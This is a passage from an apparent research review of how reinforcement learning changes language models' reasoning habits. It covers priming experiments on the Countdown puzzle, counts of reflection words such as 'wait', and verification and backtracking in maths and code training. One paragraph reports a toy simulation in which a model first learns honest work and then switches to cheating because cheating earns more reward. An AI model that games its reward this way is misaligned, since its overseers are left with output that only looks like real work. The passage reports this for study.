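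$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1 - p_2)(r - \bar r)$$

Suppose a model checks its answer to an equation by substituting it back in 30% of responses, repeats the calculation in 10%, and doesn't check in the other 60%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that either check guarantees a correct answer and not checking guarantees a wrong one. By the time training raises accuracy to 90%, the model substitutes its answer in 80% of responses and repeats the calculation in 10%. The increase in substitution doesn't show that it is the better check, because both checks are equally reliable.

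If the two options start out equally common, chance determines which one becomes dominant. In Geodesic's simulations, different options became dominant in runs with the same starting point, though the results varied less with larger batches and smaller updates. An option with a lower reward can also increase first if it starts out more common. In another Geodesic example, attempting a task honestly earns an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1. When cheating starts out rare, the model first learns to do the task honestly, then switches to cheating with enough further training. Geodesic presents these results as aids to intuition, not as evidence about language models.

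A behavior can increase even when it is more common in wrong responses. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, found this for response length in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small instruction-tuned model. They trained it with GRPO on competition mathematics, with a prompt format that skipped its usual thinking stage. Among responses to the same question, longer ones were correct slightly less often (the covariance between correctness and log length was −0.0042). Yet the average response grew from 585 tokens to 964 in the first ten training steps.

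Their explanation is that some changes to a model's parameters affect its output much more than others. They break the covariance down into contributions from many directions of change, plus a remainder that no change in the parameters can affect. For direction $k$, let $z_k$ be its link with length, $r_k$ its link with reward and $\mu_k$ the sensitivity of the output to it. Then

$$\text{covariance} = \sum_k z_k r_k + \text{remainder}, \qquad \text{initial change in length} = \sum_k \mu_k z_k r_k$$

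Suppose one direction contributes +0.002 to the covariance and the rest contribute −0.006 in total, so the covariance is −0.004. If the output is 50 times as sensitive to the first direction as to the others, the weighted sum is 50 × 0.002 − 0.006 = 0.094. This is positive, so responses get longer. Lin and colleagues compare this to an equation in quantitative genetics that relates selection on one trait to changes in others.

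In the model Lin and colleagues studied, the most sensitive direction made words of transition and reflection more likely, and made the model less likely to give a final answer and stop. They calculated that if training relied less on the most sensitive directions, the first training step would keep 87–96% of its expected gain in accuracy but lose 85–87% of the expected growth in length and all of the growth in reflection words. This suggests that most of the early reflection accompanied the gain in accuracy without causing it. Over a full training run, however, strongly suppressing these directions reduced accuracy considerably, so the longer reasoning seems to have helped eventually.

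The equation correctly predicted whether responses would get longer or shorter in all three settings Lin and colleagues tested. In one, a prompt asked for a direct answer within 32 tokens, and responses shrank from 28.8 tokens to 8 within five steps. However, responses grew in the first mathematics run even though the actual GRPO gradient at the first step pointed toward slightly shorter ones. Lin and colleagues attribute the later growth to the sensitive directions, whose effects accumulate across steps, while the effects of other directions mostly don't align. All three tests also used the same small model, which had learned a thinking mode in earlier training that the prompt format suppressed. RL may therefore have only restored this mode, which a base model would not have.

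### When training teaches efficient backtracking

Wei and Kim prove that RL can teach a model to backtrack efficiently in a setting where imitating perfect solutions cannot. They model solving a problem as finding a path through a maze. The path from the starting point leads to a fork with $W$ branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch has $K$ stages, and at each stage $L$ parallel edges join the same two points. These edges represent different ways of taking the same step.

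The model is far simpler than a real language model. Its next move depends only on the edge it just crossed and the direction it was going, not on the target or which branches it has tried, so it has to search. After pretraining, it is equally likely to make any available move. If it reaches a dead end and goes back one stage, a single edge leads further back toward the fork, while $L$ edges lead forward again. With $L = 5$, the chance that it keeps retreating is only 1 in 6.

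Wei and Kim first train this model to imitate shortest paths. These paths contain no dead ends, so the model learns to always continue when moving forward, but its choices when moving backward don't change. After reaching a dead end, it usually starts forward again before it gets back to the fork, and returns to the same dead end. Its expected search length grows in proportion to $WL^K$, which is exponential in the depth of the maze.

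The RL model trains on its own searches, including their dead ends. It learns to follow a branch to its end and then go all the way back to the fork. The length of its search grows only in proportion to $WK$. In a simulated maze with $W = 15$, $K = 15$ and $L = 5$, the expected search settled at 900 steps, while $L^K$ is about 30 billion.

Backtracking doesn't improve steadily during this training. At first, when the model is retreating through the middle of a branch, its chance of continuing can fall. The model still often turns around for no reason, so it may be leaving a dead end or may have turned around on its way to the target. As its forward moves become more reliable, a backward move is more likely to mean that it has reached a dead end, and continuing to retreat becomes the better choice. A behavior's value therefore depends on how well the model does everything else, which a fixed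 $D$ can't capture.

The result depends more on the training data than on the use of RL. Wei and Kim also prove that if a model instead imitates the trained RL model's searches, which include dead ends and efficient retreats, its search again grows in proportion to $WK$. The model trained on shortest paths also improves if a separate program stops it from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction. Its search then grows in proportion to $WKL$ instead of $WL^K$.

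The proof also relies on a penalty for length. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus an amount proportional to the number of steps. Every search continues until it reaches the target, so rewards differ only in the penalty. With a reward for success alone, the model would learn nothing, and rejection fine-tuning on its own successful searches would keep all of them and, on average, leave it unchanged. Wei and Kim expect a fixed limit on length to work like the penalty, since slow searches would then fail, but they don't prove it. Language models usually train under such a limit.

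The exponential slowdown in the maze comes from having to retreat one edge at a time. When a model writes out a solution to a Countdown puzzle, it can return to the original numbers in one sentence, however many steps it has taken, so never having practiced retreating would slow it down much less than in the maze.

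## The Countdown experiments on Qwen and Llama

If training can reinforce only what a model already does, two models with different reasoning behaviors should gain different amounts from the same reward. Gandhi and colleagues tested this by training two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, and Qwen gained much more. The researchers then changed Llama's behaviors in several ways before training to see which changes closed the gap.

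### The puzzle and the first comparison

In one example puzzle, the goal is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. A solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Half of the puzzles had three starting numbers and half had four.

Countdown takes more searching than mathematical knowledge. At each step, the player picks two of the available numbers and an operation, and replaces the pair with the result. With four numbers, there are 6 possible pairs at the first step, then 3, then 1, with four operations to choose from each time. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) count 1,152 possible paths in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. Checking an attempt is far easier than finding a solution, because the player only has to compare the result with the target.

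Gandhi and colleagues trained the models with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO compares each response's reward with a second network's estimate of the expected reward, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. They chose PPO because it was more stable, though other algorithms reached similar accuracy. Each run lasted 250 steps, with 256 puzzles per step and four responses to each puzzle. A correct answer earned 1 point, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1.

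Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy rose. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama did little of either throughout training. Qwen already used all four behaviors much more often than Llama before training. Size didn't account for this gap. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times as large as the small Llama, used the behaviors more often than the small Llama but less often than Qwen, and it still rarely backtracked.

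So far this is a correlation across two models, and Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, including their training text. The rest of the study therefore changes one model at a time.

### Priming and its controls

Priming is a short round of fine-tuning on examples that display chosen behaviors. Gandhi and colleagues had a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the examples, with instructions to use only the chosen behaviors. One set of examples used all four behaviors, one used only backtracking, and three each combined backtracking with one other behavior. Each set covered 1,200 puzzles, 1,000 of them for training, and the models went through the training examples five times before RL began.

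The other interventions test simpler explanations for any improvement:

| Change to Llama before RL | Result after RL | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 30% | – |
| Traces with backtracking, alone or with other behaviors | Substantial gains, up to Qwen's level or above | The starting behaviors matter |
| Empty traces | About 30–35% | Any fine-tuning in this format would help |
| Placeholder tokens, as long as the four-behavior traces | About 30–35% | Longer responses would help whatever they contained |
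| Four-behavior traces that all reach wrong answers | Same as with correct traces | Llama needed to see correct solutions |
| Mathematical text rich in the behaviors | About Qwen's level | Only Countdown examples would help |
| Mathematical text poor in the behaviors | Limited gains | Any extra mathematical text would help |

The result with wrong solutions is the most surprising, but a wrong solution can still contain good reasoning habits. Suppose a trace for the puzzle above computes (30 + 25 + 3) × 4 = 232, rejects it as far too high, tries 30 − 25 + 3 + 4 = 12, rejects that as too low, and then gives a wrong answer. Both checks are correct. A model that imitates this trace learns to reject a bad attempt and try another, and the later reward for correct answers can teach it which attempts are good.

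The placeholder control shows that extra tokens alone don't help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the four behaviors. Claude's traces also contained real calculations by a stronger model, while the placeholders contained no arithmetic. A better control would have been equally long traces that tried sensible combinations without backtracking. All five behavior sets included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification or subgoal setting would have helped without it.

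### Changing what Llama had read

Priming on Countdown puzzles might teach habits that work only on Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried to give Llama the behaviors through ordinary mathematical text. They first used a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to measure how common the behaviors were in 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were infrequent, perhaps because most published mathematics presents a finished solution and leaves out the failed attempts.

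They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one from documents that contained the behaviors and the other from documents that showed almost none. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a passage of thinking and an answer. Llama was further pretrained on each set and then trained with RL on Countdown. The version trained on the first set improved about as much as Qwen during RL and kept using the behaviors throughout. The version trained on the second set improved little and behaved much like the original Llama.

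This is a better control than the placeholders, since both sets contain real mathematics in the same format. But the source documents weren't the only difference between the sets, because Qwen was told to include the behaviors in its rewritten thinking only for the first set. Qwen may therefore have added some of that set's checking and backtracking itself. The experiment shows that text rich in these behaviors can prepare a model for RL, but not that picking the right human-written pages would be enough.

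### Which primed behaviors survived

After Llama was primed with all four behaviors, RL increased its use of backtracking and verification and decreased its use of subgoal setting and backward chaining. However, subgoal setting and backward chaining persisted when the priming traces had paired them only with backtracking.

Gandhi and colleagues interpret this as RL strengthening the behaviors that prove useful and suppressing the rest. That fits Countdown, where a model that can try a combination, reject it and move on may gain little from planning, especially with only 1,024 tokens for the whole response. If a model doesn't verify its results, setting subgoals could partly make up for it. For example, a model that has set a subgoal of making 8, to multiply by 4, can reject a 6.

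Training has little effect on a behavior that appears in nearly every response, so such a behavior can persist without being useful. The backtracking-and-subgoal set may have produced this situation.

### From stated to silent checking

Late in training, Qwen changed how it checked its attempts. Earlier responses assessed results in words, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later responses tried combinations without comment until one worked. In the puzzle with target 32, the model would write (30 + 25 + 3) × 4 = 232 and move on to the next expression. It must still have detected the right answer in some way, because it stopped there.

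In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model for signs that it recognizes when an attempt has succeeded. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown in a separate run, and its responses settled into a fixed pattern of listed attempts, each marked with a note such as "(not 28)" or "(this works)". From the model's internal activations just before each note, a simple classifier could predict whether the attempt had succeeded, with accuracy above 90% in most layers. The model had apparently compared the result with the target before it wrote the note.

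Attention heads, components that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position, did much of the checking. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of the 576 heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the question when the model reached a correct result. Disabling as few as three of them stopped the model from recognizing correct answers. The base model had similar components, so RL probably didn't have to build the checking mechanism from scratch.

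Their printed trace also shows that this check is narrow, because it only compares a result with the target. The model computes 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 and marks it "(not 28)". The true result is 6, so the note is correct but the arithmetic is wrong. If the model had made an arithmetic error on a combination that does equal 28, this check wouldn't have caught it.

The two runs used the same base model and the same kind of puzzle, but one ended with silent checks and the other with brief written ones, which suggests that the reward doesn't strongly favor either. Qin and colleagues found that writing out less can even help. They trained very small models, with 17 million parameters, to imitate a search program's attempts at Countdown. A model trained on traces with one step of each search left out did better than one trained on full traces.

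A model may therefore need written checks more at the start of training than at the end. Writing out whether each attempt worked could help it learn to search, and it could then keep searching without writing those verdicts. Gandhi and colleagues didn't test whether a model that started with silent checks could learn just as well.

### Repeating the priming experiment

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the control that the original study lacked. They used a search program to write priming traces with an exact number of backtracks. A trace with no backtracks went directly to the solution, while a trace with one took a wrong branch, returned to the last good point and then finished correctly. They then trained each primed model with PPO. Their scores aren't comparable with the original ones because they used puzzles with four to six numbers and instruction-tuned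 models.

| Backtracks per priming trace | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |

Priming with one backtrack per trace raised accuracy by at least 20 percentage points in all three models, compared with priming on traces that had correct arithmetic and no backtracking. The traces with backtracks were also longer, but length can't fully explain the gain, because the longest traces left both Qwen models less accurate than traces with no backtracks did. Llama and Qwen finished almost level when primed without backtracks (first row), so this priming seems to have erased any advantage Qwen had at the start.

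Cai and colleagues also confirmed that wrong solutions can be useful for priming, as long as they are attempts at the puzzle in the question. They separated an RL-trained model's traces on several kinds of puzzle into correct and failed ones. On nearly every task, priming a fresh model with the failed traces changed its later accuracy in the same direction as priming it with the correct ones. But when they paired each of their best backtracking traces with a different puzzle, RL barely made progress.

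All the original priming traces came from Claude, a stronger model, so Llama might have learned something from them besides the reasoning behaviors. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) built traces without a stronger model. They sampled 64 attempts at each puzzle from the model they were going to train, asked the same model to judge each attempt, and kept only the accurate judgments. They then joined several of the model's attempts and judgments into one long trace with phrases such as "Let me reconsider", always ending on a correct attempt.

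They applied this to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained it on puzzles with three numbers and tested it on puzzles with four to six:

| Preparation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| Own correct answers (STaR) | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| Traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 11.7% | 21.2% |
| Own attempts, rearranged | 2.8% | 25.1% |

The rearranged traces barely improved the model before RL but led to the highest score after it. Preparing the model with its own correct answers, without the added structure, was worse than no preparation. Sprague and colleagues also found an advantage over RL alone with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. These results make it hard to attribute the original result entirely to Claude's better arithmetic. However, they don't separate the effect of backtracking from that of checking, because every trace contained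 explicit judgments and most of the longer ones also contained retries.

A similar effect appears outside puzzles. In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) studied models that answer questions by searching the web repeatedly. They identified four useful behaviors, such as checking a claim against several sources and changing the search when it isn't working. They primed Qwen3-1.7B and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with examples from a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Compared with RL alone, priming improved scores by 37.2% in relative terms on three web-search tests, and by 6.2% on seven tests that require combining facts.

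Here too, examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as those with correct ones, and the unprimed models didn't develop the behaviors during RL. But the examples with all four behaviors were longer, averaging 6.8 steps on the web tasks, compared with 4.6 for randomly chosen examples. Jin and colleagues gave each group the same total number of steps to learn from, but the individual examples still differed in length, so some of the gain may have come from learning to keep searching.

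### Whether the behaviors are necessary

The causal evidence for Llama on Countdown is good because the same model went through the same RL after different preparation, and the preparation changed the outcome. Adding the behaviors was enough to produce a large gain, at least when the examples also contained real attempts at the puzzle.

Gandhi and colleagues describe the behaviors as necessary. Priming can't establish that, because it shows only what happens when someone adds them. To test necessity, a researcher would have to remove the behaviors from a model that has them and leave everything else unchanged. In their closest test, they primed Qwen with empty traces, after which it stopped exploring the behaviors and did worse. But empty traces teach a model to skip its working, so they remove the arithmetic too. The zero-backtrack row in the experiment by Cai and colleagues is a cleaner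 test, and even there RL with priming raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 0.4% to 38.9%.

Other results also count against a general claim of necessity. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained instruction-tuned versions of the same two models on Countdown, without priming, and found the gap reversed:

| Training method | Qwen-2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
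| None | 10.0% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 20.1% | 35.3% |
| GRPO, groups of 30 | 32.5% | 38.8% |
| Evolution strategies | 60.5% | 51.6% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that their results confirm that RL works unevenly across models. The results do show this, but Llama did better than Qwen at the smaller size. Among the larger models they tested, the 7B Qwen beat the 8B Llama by 55.1% to 42.8% under PPO, and the two were almost level under GRPO with groups of 30.

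Instruction tuning may have taught Llama to check its work, in which case the reversal would fit the original explanation, but accuracy figures can't show whether it did. The training settings could also matter. Qiu and colleagues tuned them separately for each model because RL made little progress with poor settings, while Gandhi and colleagues list a single set for PPO. Part of the original gap might therefore reflect settings that happened to suit Qwen. This objection applies less to the effect of priming, which was measured by comparing Llama with Llama.

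The last row of the table raises a different difficulty, because Llama reached 51.6% without any priming when it was trained with evolution strategies. The researchers made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to its parameters, scored each copy's answers, and moved the model toward the changes that scored well. Unlike ordinary RL, this method doesn't reinforce sampled responses token by token. Llama's poor result under ordinary RL therefore didn't reflect a limit on what it could learn from a reward for correct answers. The model may have acquired the four behaviors during this training, but if so, it didn't need a stock of examples to start from.

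Qin and colleagues offer the clearest case of a model improving without backtracking. They trained one small model to imitate a search program, including its dead ends, and another only on direct solutions. Before RL, the direct model had a higher pass@k on Countdown than the search model for the same amount of computation. GRPO then raised the direct model's pass@1 to just over 40%, with most of the gain on puzzles it had already solved at least once in 64 tries. The model also lost much of the variety that had made repeated attempts useful.

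The backtracking model gained more consistently. With 4,096 tokens per response, it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles after GRPO, while the search program it had learned from solved only 57%. Its searches also became less like the program's. These models were trained only on Countdown, so comparing them avoids the many differences between Qwen and Llama, but they are far from ordinary language models.

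These results are consistent with a narrower version of the original claim, close to Gandhi and colleagues' initial hypothesis that a model needs such behaviors to make good use of longer responses. In Countdown this is almost true by definition. A correct solution takes only a few lines, so extra length is useful mainly for further attempts, and a model that never abandons an attempt can't make any. But on Arc-1D, a puzzle about finding the rule that transforms a row of cells, Cai and colleagues got the best results from all three models with no backtracks in the priming traces. On Sudoku, five backtracks worked best for the two Qwen models and ten for Llama. A long proof or calculation can also use thousands of tokens without backtracking, so the Countdown experiments give little reason to expect backtracking to matter as much for such problems.

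## What grows and what shrinks across models, mathematics and code

On Countdown, RL made the primed Llama backtrack and verify more often and set subgoals less often. In mathematics and programming, responses usually get longer, but verification and backtracking increase greatly in some models and barely change in others. Accuracy can rise substantially in either case.

### Longer traces and the "aha moment"

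The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning traces grew longer throughout training. To measure reflection, three people each proposed words that suggest it, and the company merged their lists into ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. Some are poor signs of reflection, because "but" is common in any English text and "evaluate" is a standard instruction in mathematics.

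Longer responses may account for most of that increase. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to both DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The average correct response grew eightfold, from 621 characters before RL to 4,965 after it. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek-AI counted words in a different set of responses and doesn't mention adjusting its counts for length, but it suggests that reflective words as a group made up no larger a share of the text at the end of training than at the start.

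The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. The one-logit model also predicts a long delay when a useful behavior starts out very rare. However, at step 8,200 the company raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Some of the spikes could have come from the higher limit.

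The "aha moment" comes from a trace by an intermediate version of the model. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation. Later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", goes back to the original equation and starts squaring both sides again. DeepSeek-AI prints only part of the trace, and the algebra shown before the interruption is correct. The excerpt shows the model starting over, but not finding an error or a better method.

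### Reflection before RL

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base with the prompt format DeepSeek-AI had used for R1-Zero, and found that a fair number of its responses already contained self-reflection. In one, about Pascal's triangle, the base model writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, also reflected sometimes. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning amplified this behavior.

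Their count was fairly strict, because a response had to pass both a keyword search and a check by GPT-4o-mini. They left "wait" and "try again" off the keyword list because these produced too many false positives. Each test still produced false positives that the other could catch. The keyword search flagged a response that said to "increase *k* and check again", which only describes the next search step. GPT-4o-mini flagged one that moved from 496 to 492 while looking for a multiple of both 3 and 4. The combined test misses reflection that uses none of the listed words, and model families differ in their vocabulary. Llama models often wrote "think again", while Qwen2.5 models tended to use phrases such as "double-check" and "re-examine".

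Liu and colleagues also tested whether reflection was associated with correct answers in R1-Zero. For each question that had prompted reflection at least once in eight tries, they sampled 100 more responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection may still have helped on those questions, since, like backtracking, it may occur mainly in attempts that are already going badly.

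### The word "wait" in other models

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted "wait" in a much wider range of models. They examined 18 training runs that applied RL directly to base models that hardly ever used the word. The median gain on MATH-500 was 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 runs the trained model still used "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained from a Qwen2.5 base model, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and used "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openings such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it. The Qwen2.5 base model scores badly with the prompt format used in the test, which accounts for part of the accuracy gain.

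The word did multiply in two models that already used it often:

| Base model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3% → 84.9% |
| MiMo-7B (Xiaomi) | 4.95 → 6.62 | 65.8% → 76.4% |

This fits the rule that training reinforces what a model already does, but a behavior that is common at the start doesn't necessarily become more common. Kou and colleagues trained a base model that already used "wait" with their own GRPO recipe, which had no penalty for drifting from the base model, and its use of the word didn't increase. In another experiment, they taught a model to use "wait" by fine-tuning, and the same recipe removed it. The details of the algorithm therefore affect which behaviors grow, even when the reward is always for correct answers.

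They also tested whether such words are a response to real errors. They gave each model the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether a word such as "wait" or "actually" appeared within the next two sentences. After RL, OLMo-3 was better at telling the two versions apart, but it also used such words more readily in general, so real errors explain only part of the increase.

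In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on about 8,000 competition problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but the reflection words "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" became no more common. Its responses got shorter and then longer, but never longer than the base model's. They grew longer as the model moved back toward the base model's behavior. Yeo and colleagues suspect that a penalty for drifting from the base model was restoring the original length, and that the model wasn't learning to reason for longer.

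### Verification and backtracking

In one of the broadest comparisons, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten base models with GRPO on about 8,000 school and competition problems each, giving 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for format. GPT-4o then checked each response to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and enumeration (trying possible cases one by one).

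| Base model | Main change in behavior | OlympiadBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% of responses | 11.6% → 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Verification and enumeration rose 3–4 times | 4.7% → 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verification and enumeration rose 3–4 times | 3.1% → 5.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Subgoal setting rose 4–5 times | 6.5% → 21.0% |
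| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Subgoal setting rose 4–5 times | 2.8% → 8.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Little change | 30.1% → 40.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Little change | 31.1% → 46.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Low throughout | 2.4% → 4.1% |

A larger change in behavior does not reliably mean a larger gain in accuracy. After training, Llama-3.1-8B checked its work several times as often but gained only about 2 points in accuracy, while Qwen-2.5-32B gained 15 points with little change in behavior. Zeng and colleagues attribute the small change in behavior to the larger Qwen models having strong reasoning habits from the start, and a behavior that is already common can't increase much.

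Some of the increases may also be side effects of longer responses. DeepSeek-Math-7B's average response grew from around 300 tokens to more than 1,200. If checks were rare and their rate per token stayed the same, the added length alone would make a response almost four times as likely to contain one, about the increase measured using GPT-4o. Length can't explain Mistral-Small-24B's increase in the same way, because a model that checked its work in 1% of responses would need responses about 70 times as long to reach 50% at the same rate per token.

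Mistral-Small-24B also shows that a reasoning habit can spread without its usual vocabulary. Kou and colleagues tested the trained version on MATH-500 and found fewer than 0.01 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens. In the example that Zeng and colleagues print, the model substitutes a solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails and writes "let's try another possibility", which is verification and backtracking under almost any definition. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) notes that Xie and colleagues' replication of DeepSeek's training likewise produced complex self-correction without the humanlike "wait, wait" tone.

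GPT-4o may still have overcounted. Kou and colleagues found that using language-model judges instead of human labelers to measure how often a model revises its work can reverse the measured trend. The jump from nearly 0% to about 50% is large enough that some real increase is likely, but the smaller changes in the table are less certain.

Longer responses can also contain less exploration. Yeo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a Llama-3.1-8B model already fine-tuned on long reasoning traces, with a reward based on both correctness and length. With enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used "alternatively" less often, which they took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. A penalty for repetition shortened the responses and improved test scores.

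The same study found that one training setting made the model switch approaches more often but perform worse, so more backtracking isn't always an improvement. RL algorithms can discount the final reward so that tokens further from the end get less credit. With a discount of 1% per token, a step 500 tokens before the end would get less than 1% of the reward. When Yeo and colleagues discounted the correctness reward more heavily, the model quickly gave up on approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. They suggest that the training gave too little credit to early steps that help only later.

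Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, also report self-checking in a much larger model, which had a trillion parameters and was trained without any human-written reasoning examples. They list self-verification and structured formatting among the behaviors that appeared without explicit supervision. But they did more than reward correct answers. After a first round of RL, they kept the shortest correct trace for each question, had the model find and remove redundant parts, and trained the base model on the edited traces before resuming RL. The final model's tidy structure may be partly due to that editing.

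### Subgoals and planning

In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, subgoal setting grew most in the two smallest Qwen models and changed little in the models that could already work step by step. This growth is the opposite of what happened to the primed Llama on Countdown. A 0.5B model may gain a lot from breaking an olympiad problem into parts, while a Countdown solution has at most three calculations.

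Zhang and colleagues also found more planning than self-checking. They analyzed correct responses from three Qwen models to problems the models had previously failed, 87 in mathematics and 37 in science for Qwen2.5-7B. Subgoal setting and summarization appeared most often. Verification, backtracking, backward chaining and anticipation barely appeared in Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics responses. They were more noticeable in Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on demonstrations of reasoning, but backtracking and backward chaining were still uncommon.

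The classifier's loose definition of subgoal setting makes that result more likely. Looking only at correct responses does too, because a response that finds the right approach immediately has nothing to abandon. The results still suggest that Qwen2.5-7B solved many of its new problems without visibly correcting itself.

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the order in which models improve. They extracted phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that occurred in the most solutions. They classified words in these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", as planning and all other words, including calculations, as execution.

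Across eight language and vision-language models, training usually had two overlapping phases. The model first came to assign much higher probabilities to the execution words it wrote. Then its planning phrases became more varied, while responses lengthened and accuracy kept rising. The first phase was short or absent in some of the stronger models. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model must first learn to calculate reliably, since one slip can ruin a solution, and that further gains come mainly from better planning.

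Their measure of variety is entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of planning phrases that are of type $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a model uses three planning phrases in proportions of 80%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 0.92 bits. If it later uses them equally, the entropy rises to 1.58 bits, even if the total number of planning phrases hasn't changed. Entropy can therefore rise without planning becoming more frequent. We also can't tell from the rise which kind of planning has changed, because the phrases include deduction and backtracking as well as new approaches. Confidence is a similarly weak measure of execution, because a model can be confident when it multiplies incorrectly.

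The two-phase account is plausible, and Wang and colleagues support it with an algorithm that gives planning words extra weight in training and outperforms strong baselines. But the order may not hold for every model, because the smallest Qwen models began setting subgoals when their calculations were presumably still unreliable.

### Code

Traces from models trained on code show similar habits. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to fix real bugs from GitHub. The model received a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, reasoned in writing and then proposed edits. In one trace, it examines a line that splits a to-do item at a colon, concludes that the problem is elsewhere and moves on to a second piece of code.

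Some of these habits also appeared on tasks outside the training set. When asked for a short function, the trained model considered edge cases and compared several ways of writing it. On a geometry problem about two ellipses and a square, it set subgoals, finding the intercepts, then the intersections, then the length of each side. These are selected traces, so they show that the model had the habits but not how much RL increased them. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, which could have taught it some of them.

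In this experiment, Wei and colleagues used a reward that is unusual for code. During training, they scored the model's edit from 0 to 1 by how closely its text matched the edit that the developers had accepted, rather than by running tests. Badly formatted responses scored −1. A patch that writes "<" where the correct one has "<=" would score nearly 1 even if the program still failed, while a working fix written in a different style could score much lower. This reward favors finding the right place in the code and predicting what a developer would do there. It gives the model less reason to check that the program works than a reward for passing tests would.

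DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on programming problems with test cases, but DeepSeek-AI's word counts don't separate code from mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also often writes Python when answering mathematics questions, although nothing runs the code and the model makes up the output. In the training run by Yeo and colleagues, the share of responses with Python fell and then rose. A classifier might label such a passage as a check, but the check is only as reliable as the model's own calculation.

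An agent that can run code has less need to check it in writing. Suppose it traces a function in writing before training, but runs a test and reads the result after training. Written verification would fall even though the agent's checking became more reliable. A classifier applied only to the reasoning between actions would record a decline, so a fair count would have to include the tests. If every attempt already ran a full set of tests, RL would also do little to reinforce written checks, because responses with and without them would succeed at similar rates.

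Access to a tool doesn't ensure that a model learns to check with it, as the unprimed web-search models of Jin and colleagues showed.

### How the task shapes the result

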